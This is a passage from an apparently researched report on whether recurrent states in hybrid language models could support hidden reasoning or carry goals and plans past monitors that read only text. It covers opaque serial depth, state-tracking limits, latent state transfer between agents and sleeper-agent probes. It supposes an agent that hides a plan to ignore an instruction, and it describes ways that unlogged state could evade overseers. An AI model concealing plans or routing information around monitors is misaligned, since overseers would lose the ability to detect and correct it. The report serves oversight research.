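Young's notation makes the key and value sides easy to confuse. The paper denotes a write by kvᵀ, with the key first, but an atom by vwᵀ, with the key side second. The formula multiplies w by the query and v by the word's vector, so w is the key side. The main formula also omits the output projection, which Young includes when choosing edits.

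Like the logit lens, the formula assumes that all later layers pass the change along unaltered. In a 24-layer model, many layers after layer 9 could transform it. The Jacobian lens estimates their average effect.

Young reports that the formula explains the measured changes with a median R² of 0.98 per atom, where 1 is a perfect match. According to the appendix, Young fitted the factor G to the measurements, with a separate value for each combination of prompt, atom and word, although the main text describes the result as a prediction with no fitted parameters. With that much flexibility, the high R² shows little more than that the score changes in proportion to the size of the edit. R² was also high only for words to which the model already gave a high probability. For the word ranked 50th, it was about 0.05.

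A further test showed that the formula can often predict whether an edit will make a word more or less likely, but not by how much. Each of the 2,000 trials used the formula to choose what to write for a given word, added it at one position, and compared the predicted change with the measured one. The predicted direction was right in 84.6 percent of trials, but R² across all trials was −0.06, which is slightly worse than predicting the average change every time. R² was also negative on Mamba-2 and Qwen3.5-4B.

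### Edits during generation

Young tested whether such edits could change what the small model writes, using the formula to choose a direction for each of eight target words. For each word, Young added the direction to the state of one head at three consecutive positions, let the model generate 20 tokens, and checked whether the word appeared. Before the edits, two of the words ranked between 100th and 1,000th in the model's predictions, and the other six were far less likely.

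| Size of each edit, relative to a normal write | Targets ranked 100–1,000 | All eight targets |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 33.3% | 8.3% |
| 1.5 times | 66.7% | 16.7% |
| 3 times | 100% | 25.0% |
| 6 times | 66.7% | 16.7% |

The six unlikely words did not appear at any dose, though their rankings rose by thousands of places. The largest edits worked less well than the medium ones, which Young attributes to the edit overwhelming the rest of the context.

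The 100 percent success rate comes from 300 trials, but these used only two words and 30 prompts. Every rate for this group is an exact multiple of one-third, which suggests that many trials repeated the same few outcomes.

The experiment shows that a change to one head's state can put a chosen word into the text. Young calculated the edits from the model's own weights without using any learned atoms, so the result is not evidence that the dictionary works. It also doesn't show that the model normally stores words this way, because a successful edit need not recreate the model's usual activity. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) found that steering can work with vectors 26 or 77 times as long as the change that occurs naturally. Young's edits were much closer to natural size, but they were still three times as large as a normal write and were repeated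 at three positions. The same approach had no effect on Mamba-2 in 3,600 trials.

Two other experiments did use learned atoms. In the first, Young deleted the write at 150 positions where a particular atom was active. This lowered the log-probability of the word "space" by a median of 0.116 nats, but the word already ranked around 68,000th, so the change could hardly affect the text. Young also chose "space" because its log-probability fell the most, apparently at these same positions, which exaggerates the effect. Adding the atom at positions where it was not normally active had no significant effect, even at four times its usual strength.

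The second experiment amplified atoms that respond to sentence boundaries in layer 9 of Qwen3.5-4B. Over 40 prompts, the model normally produced 16.8 line breaks per 400 tokens. This fell to 12.7 with the atoms at twice their usual activity at boundaries and to 11.2 at five times, then rose to 13.4 at ten times. Random atoms at ten times raised it to 19.0. The boundary atoms had a different effect from random ones, but Young ran no random comparison at five times, where the reduction was largest. A similar attempt to change how often the model used capitalised words, with atoms from layer 12, failed. Those atoms barely distinguished proper nouns from other words.

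### Unused and unstable atoms

In the main dictionary, only 316 of the 2,048 atoms were ever active on the validation texts, so about 85 percent were dead. Another training method left just 16 dead atoms, but the resulting dictionary used about 1,142 atoms to describe each state, too many for a sparse description.

Retraining with a different random seed also produced different atoms. Fewer than 1 percent had a counterpart in the other dictionary with a similarity above 0.9, although the numbers of registers and bundles stayed roughly the same. Wang and colleagues found much better agreement between two dictionaries for the same Pythia model, but they compared when atoms were active, whereas Young compared their directions. Two atoms can respond to the same tokens while pointing in different directions, so Young's figure may overstate the instability.

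An overseer could still keep one dictionary and use it consistently. Some atoms have recognisable triggers. One responds to punctuation beside the numbers in a list, and another to fragments of names just introduced in the text. But these are selected examples, and because agreement between seeds is low, a given atom may reflect chance in training more than a natural unit of the model's memory.

Scale is also a problem because each dictionary covers a single head and K3 has 6,624 recurrent heads. Information spread across several heads might not show up clearly in any one dictionary.

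### Earlier edits and later work

Young's generation experiment was not the first reported steering of the state in a recurrent layer, although the paper describes it as the first known to the author. Paulo and colleagues steered Mamba and RWKV through their states in 2024, and their version of RWKV also has a matrix-valued state. They added the difference between two whole states. Replacing individual writes with learned atoms, as Young did, does appear to be new. In September 2026, *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* reported edits to the state alone that worked in larger models, using lens directions instead of a dictionary.

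Young's paper came out in May 2026. As of early December, there appears to be no published replication and no later dictionary trained on recurrent states. A replication would be fairly easy, since Young released the code and the trained dictionaries and estimates that a standard training run takes about six hours on one H100 GPU. It could also include a dictionary trained on the writes themselves, because the model computes each token's key and value separately and both can be saved before the model mixes them into the state.

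## How much unseen step-by-step computation the recurrence allows

Reading a model's written reasoning is a good safeguard only if the model can't reason at length without writing. In a transformer, information moves up through the layers, and the only way back to the bottom is through the next token, so a long chain of reasoning has to pass through the text. A recurrent state adds another route by carrying information from one token to the next within the same layer. Over a million tokens, this could form a very long chain of unseen computation. Whether it does depends on the rule that updates the state.

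### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much unseen step-by-step computation a model can do. It treats the model as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding two numbers or applying a function to one number, and counts operations that can run at the same time as a single step. Adding eight numbers takes three steps, because a circuit can add them in four pairs, then add the four results in two pairs, then add the last two. In general, adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps.

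The researchers then mark the points in the circuit that people can read, normally the input and output tokens. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path from one readable point to the next. They use the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function, so the measure doesn't depend on how the software runs the model. Depth matters because some problems seem to need many steps in sequence, however much work a computer does in parallel. Under widely believed conjectures, planning a series of actions with uncertain results is one such problem.

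For a transformer with L layers, vectors of D numbers and a text of T tokens, the depth grows at most in proportion to L(log T + log D). This is because each layer adds up numbers across the vector and across the text, and each sum takes only a logarithmic number of steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated that Google's Gemma 3 27B has a depth of at most 11,662 at the longest context it supports. Doubling the context adds only 20 steps.

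In a general recurrent network, a path can go up one layer at most L times and across to the next token at most T times, which gives O((L + T) log D). For K3, with 93 layers and vectors of 7,168 numbers, and a text of a million tokens, the transformer expression is about 3,000 and the recurrent one about 13 million, ignoring constants. If the recurrent figure described K3, the model could do thousands of times as much unseen sequential work as a transformer of the same size.

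### A shortcut for linear updates

The figure of 13 million doesn't describe K3, because the bound covers every possible recurrent update and K3's update is linear in its state. Suppose the state is a single number h. One token changes it to 0.5h + 2, and the next token multiplies the result by 0.8 and adds 1. Together they change h to 0.8 × (0.5h + 2) + 1 = 0.4h + 2.6, which has the same form as each separate update. A circuit can work this out without knowing h, so it can combine the updates in pairs, then combine the pairs, and get through a million tokens in 20 rounds. An update that applies a nonlinear function to the state, such as tanh(0.5h + 2), has no such shortcut in general.

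The shortcut also requires every token's gates, keys and values to be available before the circuit combines the updates. They are available because no layer computes them from its own state. The shortcut would not work for a layer whose forget gate depended on its own state.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, relied on this argument in September 2026 when it published its own version of the measure. It concluded that Mamba's depth is only moderately higher than a comparable transformer's, even though software normally runs Mamba one token at a time. It concluded the same about DeltaNet, with a somewhat larger increase. The increase is larger because the circuit for a delta-rule layer has to combine matrices. In Mamba, each number in the state has its own factor, so a round takes only a step or two. Multiplying two 128 × 128 matrices takes eight steps, one to multiply the numbers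 and seven to add up 128 products, so 20 rounds take 160 steps.

A rough calculation suggests that the recurrent layers roughly double K3's serial depth. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of the Redwood post, estimates a standard transformer's depth as the number of layers times (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17), with the logarithms rounded up. For a transformer with K3's dimensions and a million tokens, this gives about 8,300. Replacing the 20 steps of attention's sum over the text with 160 steps in each of the 69 recurrent layers raises the total to about 18,000. That is a little too high, since the paper puts every open reasoning model at 17,000 or below.

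Redwood estimates that the depth of ordinary transformers grows by about 22 percent a year, so a doubling equals three to four years of normal growth. Some other designs would increase depth far more. COCONUT, an experimental method from Meta, feeds a model's final vector back into its first layer instead of producing a word, so a thousand steps would multiply the depth by a thousand.

Depth figures are comparable only when they are calculated under the same rules. Redwood's rules allow more computation in each operation, which lowers the bound for Gemma 3 1B to 1,954, from 4,490 under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' rules. Redwood's rules also count a reasoning token as readable if it got its meaning from ordinary training text and nobody has rebuilt the model to use it as a code for something else. Reasoning that has become garbled during training still counts as readable, so a low depth doesn't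 guarantee that anyone can follow what the model writes.

### Does depth count the wrong thing?

The measure gives a trivial operation the same weight as a step that uses a large part of the network. Redwood found a clear example in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which repeatedly rescales small tables of 16 numbers. The model does this twice in each of its 61 layers, and each time adds 100 steps to the count, for a total of 12,200. The rescaling has no learned parameters and could hardly contain a plan. Redwood calls the model's high score a flaw in the definition.

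The paper's assessment of K3 is less certain. It calls K3 "somewhat concerning" for monitoring because of the added depth, but probably less so than a model that reached the same depth by stacking more layers. It suggests that a better measure might weight each path by the amount of computation along it, but does not define one.

Unlike DeepSeek's, K3's extra steps multiply together matrices that depend on the text, and the product determines how the old contents of the state carry over to the new one. Whether this is harmless arithmetic or something closer to reasoning depends on what such products can compute.

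### A hidden calculation

A toy experiment tested whether small models could learn to do a calculation without writing down the steps. The models read words such as "two", "double" and "one". Their visible task was to count the letters in the words modulo 5 and write out each intermediate total. At the same time, they had to follow the words as instructions, adding two for "two" and multiplying by two for "double", also modulo 5. They could write only the final result of this second calculation. Training started with one word and moved on to longer sequences as the models succeeded.

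A four-layer Mamba did worse than a four-layer transformer, although the researcher had expected Mamba's recurrence to give it an advantage. Mamba solved the hidden task only after the researcher changed its recurrence so that the channels of the state could interact. Removing the nonlinear function that followed this mixing step made the results slightly better, so linear mixing was enough. Transformers were not very good at the task either, because they needed about three more layers for each additional step, although in principle one should be enough.

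Mamba has difficulty with the hidden task because order matters in it. Starting from 1, "two, double" gives 3 and then 6, which is 1 modulo 5, while "double, two" gives 2 and then 4. Suppose the state has five channels, one for each possible value, and only the channel for the current value is on. If the current value is 2, doubling has to turn off channel 2 and turn on channel 4. But in Mamba, nothing passes from channel 2 to channel 4, because a token can only multiply each channel by that channel's own factor. Such diagonal updates always commute, meaning that their order doesn't change their effect on the old state. For example, multiplying by 0.5 and then by 0.8 gives the same result as multiplying by 0.8 and then by 0.5.

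Mamba also adds a write at each token, and the order of the writes affects the state, since older writes have faded more. This doesn't solve the problem, because the layer can't make a write depend on which channel is on.

More layers can help. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) proves that a single diagonal layer cannot track reversible updates whose order matters, while k layers can track those that break down into k stages within which order doesn't matter. The hidden task breaks down into two such stages. The first layer counts the doublings so far. The second keeps a running sum, halving each number once for every doubling so far before adding it. (Modulo 5, halving means multiplying by 3, because 2 × 3 = 6, which is 1.) The model then doubles the sum as many times as the first layer has counted.

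For "double, two" starting from 1, the number 2 comes after one doubling, so the second layer halves it to 1 and adds it to the starting value to get 2. Doubling that once gives 4, the right answer. For "two, double", the second layer adds 2 unchanged to get 3, and one doubling gives 6, which is 1 modulo 5. Counting and adding are both commutative, so a diagonal update can do what each layer needs.

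However, trained models rarely learn such solutions. In the same paper's experiments, diagonal models with several layers struggled to learn even the reorderings of three objects, which also break down into two commuting stages. The small Mamba may therefore have failed partly because the solution was hard to learn.

### Swaps and reflections

Some kinds of state tracking don't break down into commuting stages. The standard example is following five balls through a series of swaps and saying where each one ends up. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that Mamba and an earlier SSM called S4 can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, as earlier work had shown for transformers. These are roughly the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve whatever the length of the input. If a widely held conjecture is true, tracking the balls lies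 outside TC⁰, so no fixed number of Mamba layers can do it for arbitrarily long series of swaps.

Following chess moves or the variables in a program can be just as hard, since both can encode swaps. In experiments by Merrill and colleagues, S4, Mamba and transformers all failed to learn the reordering task with a fixed number of layers, while a simple nonlinear recurrent network learned it with one. A linear layer also learned it once each input could choose a full transition matrix, which lets every part of the state affect every other part. This layer kept the shortcut for combining tokens. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) reports that one such layer can imitate any machine with N possible states using only N numbers, but the computation required rises steeply as N grows.

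Delta-rule layers fall between Mamba and these unrestricted layers. They multiply the old state by I − βkkᵀ, which mixes rows but only along the direction of one key. Suppose two rows of the state hold 3 and 1, and the key is k = (1, −1)/√2. The update keeps the sum of the rows at 4 and multiplies their difference by 1 − β. Both rows become 2 at β = 1, and they swap values at β = 2. A layer whose β never goes above 1 can therefore blend the rows but never swap them.

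A factor of 1 − β below zero is called a negative eigenvalue. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) report in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* that Grazzi and colleagues showed a linear recurrence needs something of this kind even to track parity (odd or even). Counting modulo numbers such as 3 takes updates that together rotate the state. Two reflections make a rotation, just as it takes two swaps to move three objects round in a circle. DeltaProduct, a design by Siems and colleagues, therefore applies several delta-style updates at each token.

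When a delta-rule model's updates can include reflections, the matrix products that raise its score can also let it do state tracking that Mamba cannot. It would therefore be a mistake to discount these products in the same way as DeepSeek's rescaling when counting depth. How much K3 gains depends partly on the values its β can take.

### What a layer can't do with its own state

Even with a full transition matrix, a layer cannot base its gates on what it has stored. Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the consequences in *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs*, using a task in which a model reads a starting number and then a series of tables. The model has to look up the number in the first table, look up the result in the second, and so on. An ordinary program can do this by remembering little more than the current number and where it is in the table.

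This is harder for a recurrent layer because the entry it should keep from the second table depends on what it found in the first. That result is in the layer's own state, where its gates can't use it, though the layer above can. Mamba had the same problem in Yarden and colleagues' phonebook tests. Zubić and colleagues constructed a solution for K tables that uses K + 1 layers, each with a single number in its state. As the model reads a table, one layer lets through only the entry that matches its stored number, and the next layer stores that entry.

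They also proved that a model with L layers can handle L + 3 tables only if d²p is at least some constant times N/L³, where d is the number of values in each layer's state, p is the number of bits in each value and N is the number of entries in each table. This holds for every update that is linear in the state, including the delta rule. But the bound is very loose at realistic sizes. Ignoring the constant, a model with 69 layers and only 128 values of 16 bits in each layer's state would satisfy it for tables of up to about 86 billion entries. The theorem shows that a fixed number of layers can't support arbitrarily long chains, but it does little to rule out the chains of a few dozen steps that a plan might need.

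Written reasoning helps only if the model writes it while still reading the input. Tokens generated afterward don't get around the bound, because the state has already lost what it failed to keep. If the model can insert a thought after each piece of input, a single layer can imitate any program that reads its input once and fits in the same memory. The proof has the model write its whole memory into each inserted token, which is more than an ordinary word could hold. Still, an AI agent that alternates between reading tool results and writing notes works in roughly this way, and a monitor can read the notes.

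### Errors that the update cannot correct

Even a model with the right kind of update has to apply it accurately many times. Chung and colleagues proved that this is a problem for all recurrences that are linear in their state. Suppose a layer tracks parity by storing 1 for even and −1 for odd. Two flips should return each value to where it started. In a linear recurrence, the two flips combine into a rule of the form ah + b, where h is the stored value, and only a = 1 and b = 0 return both 1 to 1 and −1 to −1. That rule also returns 1.1 to 1.1, so an error of 0.1 stays in the state. A nonlinear update could leave 1 and −1 in place while pulling 1.1 back towards 1.

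The same holds in higher dimensions. If a linear update preserves every state the model needs to tell apart, it also preserves any error along the directions that separate them. Trained models make a small new error at each step, and these errors can add up. If each step adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction, two states that are 2 apart become hard to tell apart after about 100 steps, when the total error is half the distance between them. Forgetting doesn't help, since it shrinks the difference between the states along with the error.

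Chung and colleagues trained small models on sequences of up to 60 tokens and then tested them on sequences of up to 1,000. The table gives the longest sequence on which a model was at least 90 percent accurate, first with one layer and then with two. A dash means the model did not learn the task at the training length. Each figure is the best of 81 training runs.

| Model | Parity | Counting modulo 6 | Reordering three objects |
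|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | – / 60 | – / 60 | – / – |
| Mamba-3 | 200 / 300 | 100 / 100 | – / 60 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1,000 / 1,000 | – / 100 | – / 200 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 1,000 / 1,000 | – / 100 | – / 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | 1,000 / 1,000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
| Transformer | 60 / 60 | 60 / 60 | – / – |
| Nonlinear (tanh) network | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

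The perfect parity scores are weak evidence of error correction. Each flip reverses the sign of both the state and its error, so errors can persist without growing large enough to matter. The other two tasks distinguish the designs better. The delta-rule models beat Mamba on both, but only the nonlinear network stayed accurate to the end.

To see why, the researchers added a little noise to the states of models that were reordering three objects. The nonlinear network shrank the error about 200,000-fold, while in Gated DeltaProduct the error never fell below 44 percent of its original size. The point at which errors grew to half the distance between states also predicted how long each linear model would last before failing, with a correlation of 0.87.

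One linear design, with a full transition matrix and a gate that depended only on the current token, reached 1,000 tokens on the reordering task, but its three runs with the best settings averaged 467 and varied widely. The theorem doesn't determine when a linear model will fail, and a model with small enough errors can stay accurate for many tokens.

### Whether the reassurance still holds

The researcher who ran the toy experiment found it somewhat reassuring, because Mamba seemed incapable of hidden reasoning and a version whose channels interact would run too slowly on current hardware to be worth building. Both reasons depend on Mamba's design. Delta-rule layers mix the rows of their state linearly, which was enough in the toy experiment, and they run efficiently enough for Moonshot to use them in most of K3. The difference mattered in practice when Chung and colleagues compared the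 designs. With two layers, Kimi Delta Attention could track the order of three objects as they were rearranged over 200 tokens, while Mamba did not learn the task at all.

That comparison favoured the delta-rule models because the researchers allowed negative eigenvalues. A model that keeps β at or below 1 should do worse. The models were also tiny and trained only on the tracking task. Training on ordinary text seldom rewards a long calculation that isn't written out, so a language model may not learn to do one even if its layers could. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers and penalises long written reasoning might encourage this more.

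Two weaker reasons for reassurance remain. The sequential work that a linear recurrence can hide grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Its errors also tend to build up, which limits how long it can keep updating an exact hidden quantity. Writing an intermediate result as text would give the model a clean copy to continue from, so long calculations should be more reliable when part of them is visible. But 200 tokens is already a long paragraph. Chung and colleagues also suggest that mixing in attention or nonlinear layers could correct these errors, and K3 has attention layers. None of these limits applies to information that the model stores once and doesn't update.

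A more direct test would be to repeat the toy experiment with Kimi Delta Attention, first with β capped at 1 and then at 2, and with and without attention layers. If a model learned the hidden task, a researcher could replace its recurrent state halfway through with the state from a run that had a different hidden value. If the final answer changed to match that value, the calculation would have been running in the state.

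## Whether the state could hide goals or plans from output monitoring

An AI agent could hide a plan without doing a long calculation. Suppose an agent reads its instructions at the start of a task, plans to ignore one of them at the end, and never mentions this in its written reasoning. If its recurrent state carries the plan through thousands of tokens of ordinary work, a monitor that reads only text and actions could not detect the plan until the agent acts on it. The state has enough room for this, since a short plan would fill only a tiny part of one head in K3.

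The state could hide a goal or plan from output monitoring only if it held something the text does not reveal, kept it long enough, and then changed what the model does. Experiments on language models have shown each of these separately, but only with facts and single words. Mamba-2's state held "Seattle" during a question that never named the city, slow channels preserved the first items of a list, and Nemotron 3.5 named words that researchers had injected only into its state.

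Goals and plans also differ in how much they need a memory. A goal learned in training is in the weights and can influence every token, so the model doesn't have to remember it, and a search of the recurrent state might not find it. The state matters more for things that arise during a task, such as a plan based on what the agent has just read, or a record that some condition has been met. *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models* (2019) raised a similar concern about older recurrent networks, whose hidden state can record an event and influence behaviour much later.

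### Unwritten memory in transformers

A transformer's cache can also hold information that its layers have computed but the model never writes, and the cache entries don't fade.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why written reasoning is still useful to overseers. First, a long chain of reasoning in a transformer has to pass through the text, and models that have learned from human writing usually put it in a form people can read. Second, models tend to write out reasoning even when they could do it without writing. That habit could disappear if training penalises long reasoning or if a model learns that someone is reading its reasoning.

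The argument has limits in every architecture. The visible part of the reasoning may be harmless while the incriminating part stays inside the model. Korbak and colleagues also point out that some dangerous actions may not need much reasoning. Ignoring one instruction at the end of a task is probably an example.

Most of this argument still holds for standard recurrent layers, because they never carry information down to a lower layer and only roughly double K3's serial depth. They also give the model a second place to keep information it hasn't written in its output, but a hybrid model can already keep such information in its attention cache.

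### How long an unwritten plan could last

A forget gate makes it hard to keep a plan in the recurrent state for long. In measurements of a small 15-head model, the slowest head lost half of a write every 322 tokens, which leaves less than a billionth of it after 10,000 tokens. Keeping half of a write for 100,000 tokens requires an average forget factor of at least 0.999993. A trained layer might reach that in a few channels, but under the delta rule, later tokens with similar keys can still overwrite the plan.

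The model could rewrite the plan into its state before it fades, but only a limited number of times. A layer computes its gates, keys and values without using its own state, so the model can write what layer 10 reads from its state only into the state of layer 11 or higher. A pure Mamba model with 64 layers could therefore renew a plan at most 63 times without putting any of it in the text. If the signal had a half-life of 322 tokens and the model renewed it each time it halved, the plan would last about 20,000 tokens. Putting a hint of the plan in the text would let the renewals start again from the bottom layer, where new tokens enter, but a monitor could then read the hint.

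These limits matter less in a hybrid, because a recurrent layer can pass a plan up to an attention layer, whose cache keeps it without decay. Over a very long task, an unwritten plan in K3 would probably depend more on the cache than on the recurrent state, so a monitor that read only the recurrent state could miss it.

### Rebuilding the state from a log

The recurrent state depends only on the model's weights and the tokens it has processed. Sampling each new token can involve chance, but a complete log records which token was chosen. An investigator with the weights and such a log can therefore run the tokens through the model again and examine the state at any point, perhaps with tools that did not exist when the agent ran. The log has to contain the tokens, not just the text, because the same text can sometimes be tokenized in more than one way.

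Small numerical differences complicate replay. In *LatentPort*, Villani (2026) saved the complete memory of two Qwen3.5 models after they had read a text. Restoring that memory gave exactly the same next-token scores as an uninterrupted run, but reading a text in several chunks did not give the same result as reading it in one go. A faithful replay should therefore process the tokens in the same way as the original run.

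Replaying a session's log recovers the numerical values of the state but not what they mean. The replay also comes too late to stop an action unless the overseer runs it before allowing the action. But as long as the log survives, no evidence from an ordinary session is permanently lost.

### States that travel without their text

That protection disappears when a program saves a recurrent state, discards the text that produced it, and loads the state into a later session. It weakens when one agent sends its state to another, because the receiver's transcript doesn't include the text that produced that state.

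Saving a state for reuse by the same model is routine. SGLang, for example, reuses states across requests that begin with the same text, but each request still includes that text. Villani, by contrast, transferred a memory between models of different sizes. Qwen3.5-4B processed 4,096 tokens of a document, and Qwen3.5-9B then continued from the smaller model's memory without processing the document.

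The two models have different weights, but their recurrent states have the same shape, with 24 recurrent layers of 32 heads and a 128 × 128 matrix in each head, or about 12.6 million numbers in total. Villani copied these matrices and the short convolution buffers directly. The attention caches needed a learned translation, and a small trained correction then adjusted all three. The test measured how well the larger model predicted the next 64 tokens of 64 web documents.

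| Model and memory | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 9B model after reading the document itself | 1.913 |
| 9B model with the 4B model's memory | 1.989 |
| 4B model continuing by itself | 2.042 |
| 9B model with no memory of the document | 2.842 |
| 9B model with the memory of a different document | 3.178 |

The transferred memory gave the larger model 91.8 percent of the benefit of reading the document itself. Loading another document's memory worked poorly, which shows that the improvement depended on what the memory contained.

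An earlier test on books measured the effect of the attention cache separately. The translated cache alone reduced the loss only from 3.246 to 3.115, while adding the copied recurrent matrices and convolution buffers lowered it to 2.291. The recurrent part seems to hold much of the information the model uses to predict ordinary text, even though hybrids rely mainly on attention to look up specific facts. The comparison exaggerates this somewhat, because without the copied memory the recurrent layers started uninitialised and may have disrupted the rest of the network.

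Copying the recurrent matrices also worked better than translating them with the maps Villani trained. This suggests the two models organise their recurrent memories in partly the same way, perhaps because they come from the same family. If so, a probe or lens built for one might work on the other, which would help overseers as well as agents that exchange states. Villani tested only one pair of models and transferred states in only one direction. The larger model was also given the correct text at each step, so the study doesn't show what it would write by itself or whether a plan would survive the transfer.

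Research systems already let agents communicate in similar ways. *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that send each other the recurrent and convolution states of Gated DeltaNet layers along with their attention caches. *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that sending internal activity instead of messages reduces the number of tokens and the delay, since the sender doesn't have to write a message and the receiver doesn't have to read one.

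Models without recurrent layers can also communicate this way. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026) discusses several systems in which agents pass on attention caches, including LatentMAS, which sends the keys and values for every position at every layer. In the paper's setup, the sender also runs some "latent steps" after reading its input, which produce no text to log.

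Recurrent states would still require less data transfer in such exchanges over long tasks, because they don't grow. To rebuild a state that had passed through five agents, an investigator would need all five logs, the weights of every model involved, and any translation applied along the way. One missing log could make this impossible.

### Plans in networks that play Sokoban

The best evidence that a recurrent state can hold a plan comes from networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Several teams studied a network design called DRC, which learns the game by trial and error. It runs through its three recurrent layers three times before each move, and its state holds a separate group of numbers for each square of the board.

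Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained linear probes to predict from the state which way a box would next move off each square. The probes predicted moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 percent accuracy. They then edited the state so that a probe indicated a different direction, and the box moved in that direction 49.3 percent of the time. Many of the failures involved moves that would have trapped the box. When the researchers tried every alternative direction and counted a success if any worked without trapping the box, the rate rose to 82.5 percent.

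They also trained a probe to predict the player's own future path. It did so fairly well, but editing the state along the probe's directions changed the player's moves only 7.1 percent of the time. Here too, accurate prediction did not establish that the network used what the probe had found.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found that probes on the network's state did much better than probes that saw only the board, so the plan was not simply obvious from the position. They also built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally took the short route. They then added to the state one probe vector that marked the squares on the short route as places the player would never go, and another that pointed towards the long route. The network followed the long route in 90 to 99 percent of trials, depending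 on the layer. A similar edit to the planned path of a box worked in 56 to 81 percent. Random vectors of similar size worked in at most 34 percent on average, with wide variation between vectors.

The researchers had to keep making most of these edits for as long as the network was playing. In the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, the network usually found and followed a better plan once the researchers stopped intervening. It receives the whole board as input at every step, so it can keep revising its plan and doesn't depend entirely on its memory.

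*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later measured how much the network does depend on memory. The researchers inspected the 96 channels of the state by hand and found that 59 of them directly showed planned movements, so no probe was necessary. Erasing what these 59 channels had carried over from the previous step, and letting the network recompute them from the current board, cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 percent. The number of channels erased does not explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the 59 planning channels still cut the share by 41.3 percent. The stored plan was therefore important to solving levels.

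The researchers also worked out from the network's weights how it builds a plan. It extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along the path and removes the last few steps. The same structures appeared in four other networks the researchers trained from different starting points.

Researchers have had less success finding how the network judges its plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a number in the state representing each possible plan's value and did not find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not explicitly compare complete plans. The later study found that stronger paths suppress weaker ones, which could select a plan without scoring each one. An overseer might likewise be able to read what an AI agent intends to do without finding any part of the state that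 explains why.

### From Sokoban to language models

The DRC network differs from a state-space language model in ways that make planning easier:

- Its gates depend on its own previous state, and its update is nonlinear, unlike those of a Mamba or Kimi Delta Attention layer.
- It sends the output of its top layer back to its bottom layer. Over a level of 120 moves, a plan can pass through 1,080 layers of computation without appearing in any output. In a language model with standard recurrent layers, only the text leads back to the bottom.
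- It has about 1.3 million parameters and learned a single game, so nearly all of its training rewarded planning.

Reading the plan was also easier than it would be in a language model. The network's state has the same layout as the board, so researchers knew where to look for the plan for each square. They could check whether a probe was right by looking at the network's later moves. A language model's recurrent state has no such layout, and people can describe the same plan in many different words.

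Planning in Sokoban doesn't require a recurrent state. Both Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. also found evidence of plans in a ResNet, which passes each board through a stack of layers and carries nothing over to the next move. The DRC studies show that a recurrent state can hold a plan that researchers can read and change, but not that recurrent layers make a language model more likely to form one.

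### An experiment nobody appears to have published

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a study that trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and then tried to read that objective from its recurrent state. Paulo and colleagues trained Mamba to answer wrongly in some contexts, but they probed its residual stream. In the nearest case, *What the Model Cannot See* (2026), Russinovich trained hidden behaviours into several models. In one version of the hybrid Qwen3.5-4B, Russinovich found that information travelled through the recurrent state, which the study's audits did not read directly.

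Anthropic tested linear probes on transformer "sleeper agents", models that it had trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared and then to act on a hidden goal. It trained the probes on pairs of simple exchanges in which the model answered yes or no to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. These pairs contained no information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour, but the probes still predicted when a model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 0.99.

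Those probes read the residual stream. Doing so is useful for recurrent models too, because a plan stored in a recurrent state can affect an action only after a layer reads it and adds the result to the residual stream. A good monitor there could catch the plan as the model uses it. Reading the recurrent state might reveal the plan thousands of tokens earlier, leaving time to investigate. However, planted behaviours may be easier to detect than ones that arise in ordinary training.

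To test whether a recurrent state can carry a hidden objective, a researcher could train a model to adopt one of several harmless preferences, such as recommending trains or buses, based on a cue near the start of each session. The model would then do unrelated work for thousands of tokens before a user asked for travel advice, and it would never mention the preference in its reasoning.

A probe on the state just before the user's question might succeed only because the state still contains a trace of the opening. Running the same texts through a copy of the model without the special training would test for this. If a probe does equally well on both models, it is detecting a memory of the text rather than an objective. The comparison would be more convincing if it used many differently worded openings and tested the probe on wordings left out of its training.

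The next step would be to swap recurrent states between a session in which the model favours trains and one in which it favours buses. If the advice changes to match the swapped state, and a random change of the same size has no such effect, then the state carried the preference and the model acted on it. In a hybrid model, the researcher would also have to delete the attention cache entries from before the swap. Running the experiment with and without attention layers would show how much the recurrent state adds to the memory that transformers already have.

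A second experiment could look for plans without planting any. A researcher could record the recurrent state while an agent works and train a probe to predict from it which tool the agent will use 1,000 tokens later. The agent's own actions would provide the labels, as the moves in Sokoban did. The researcher could then compare the probe's predictions with those a language model makes from the transcript. If the probe predicted better, that would show that the state contains information about future actions that a reader of the text would miss. The researcher would still need to edit the state to show that the agent relied on that information.

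### Monitors that read internal activity

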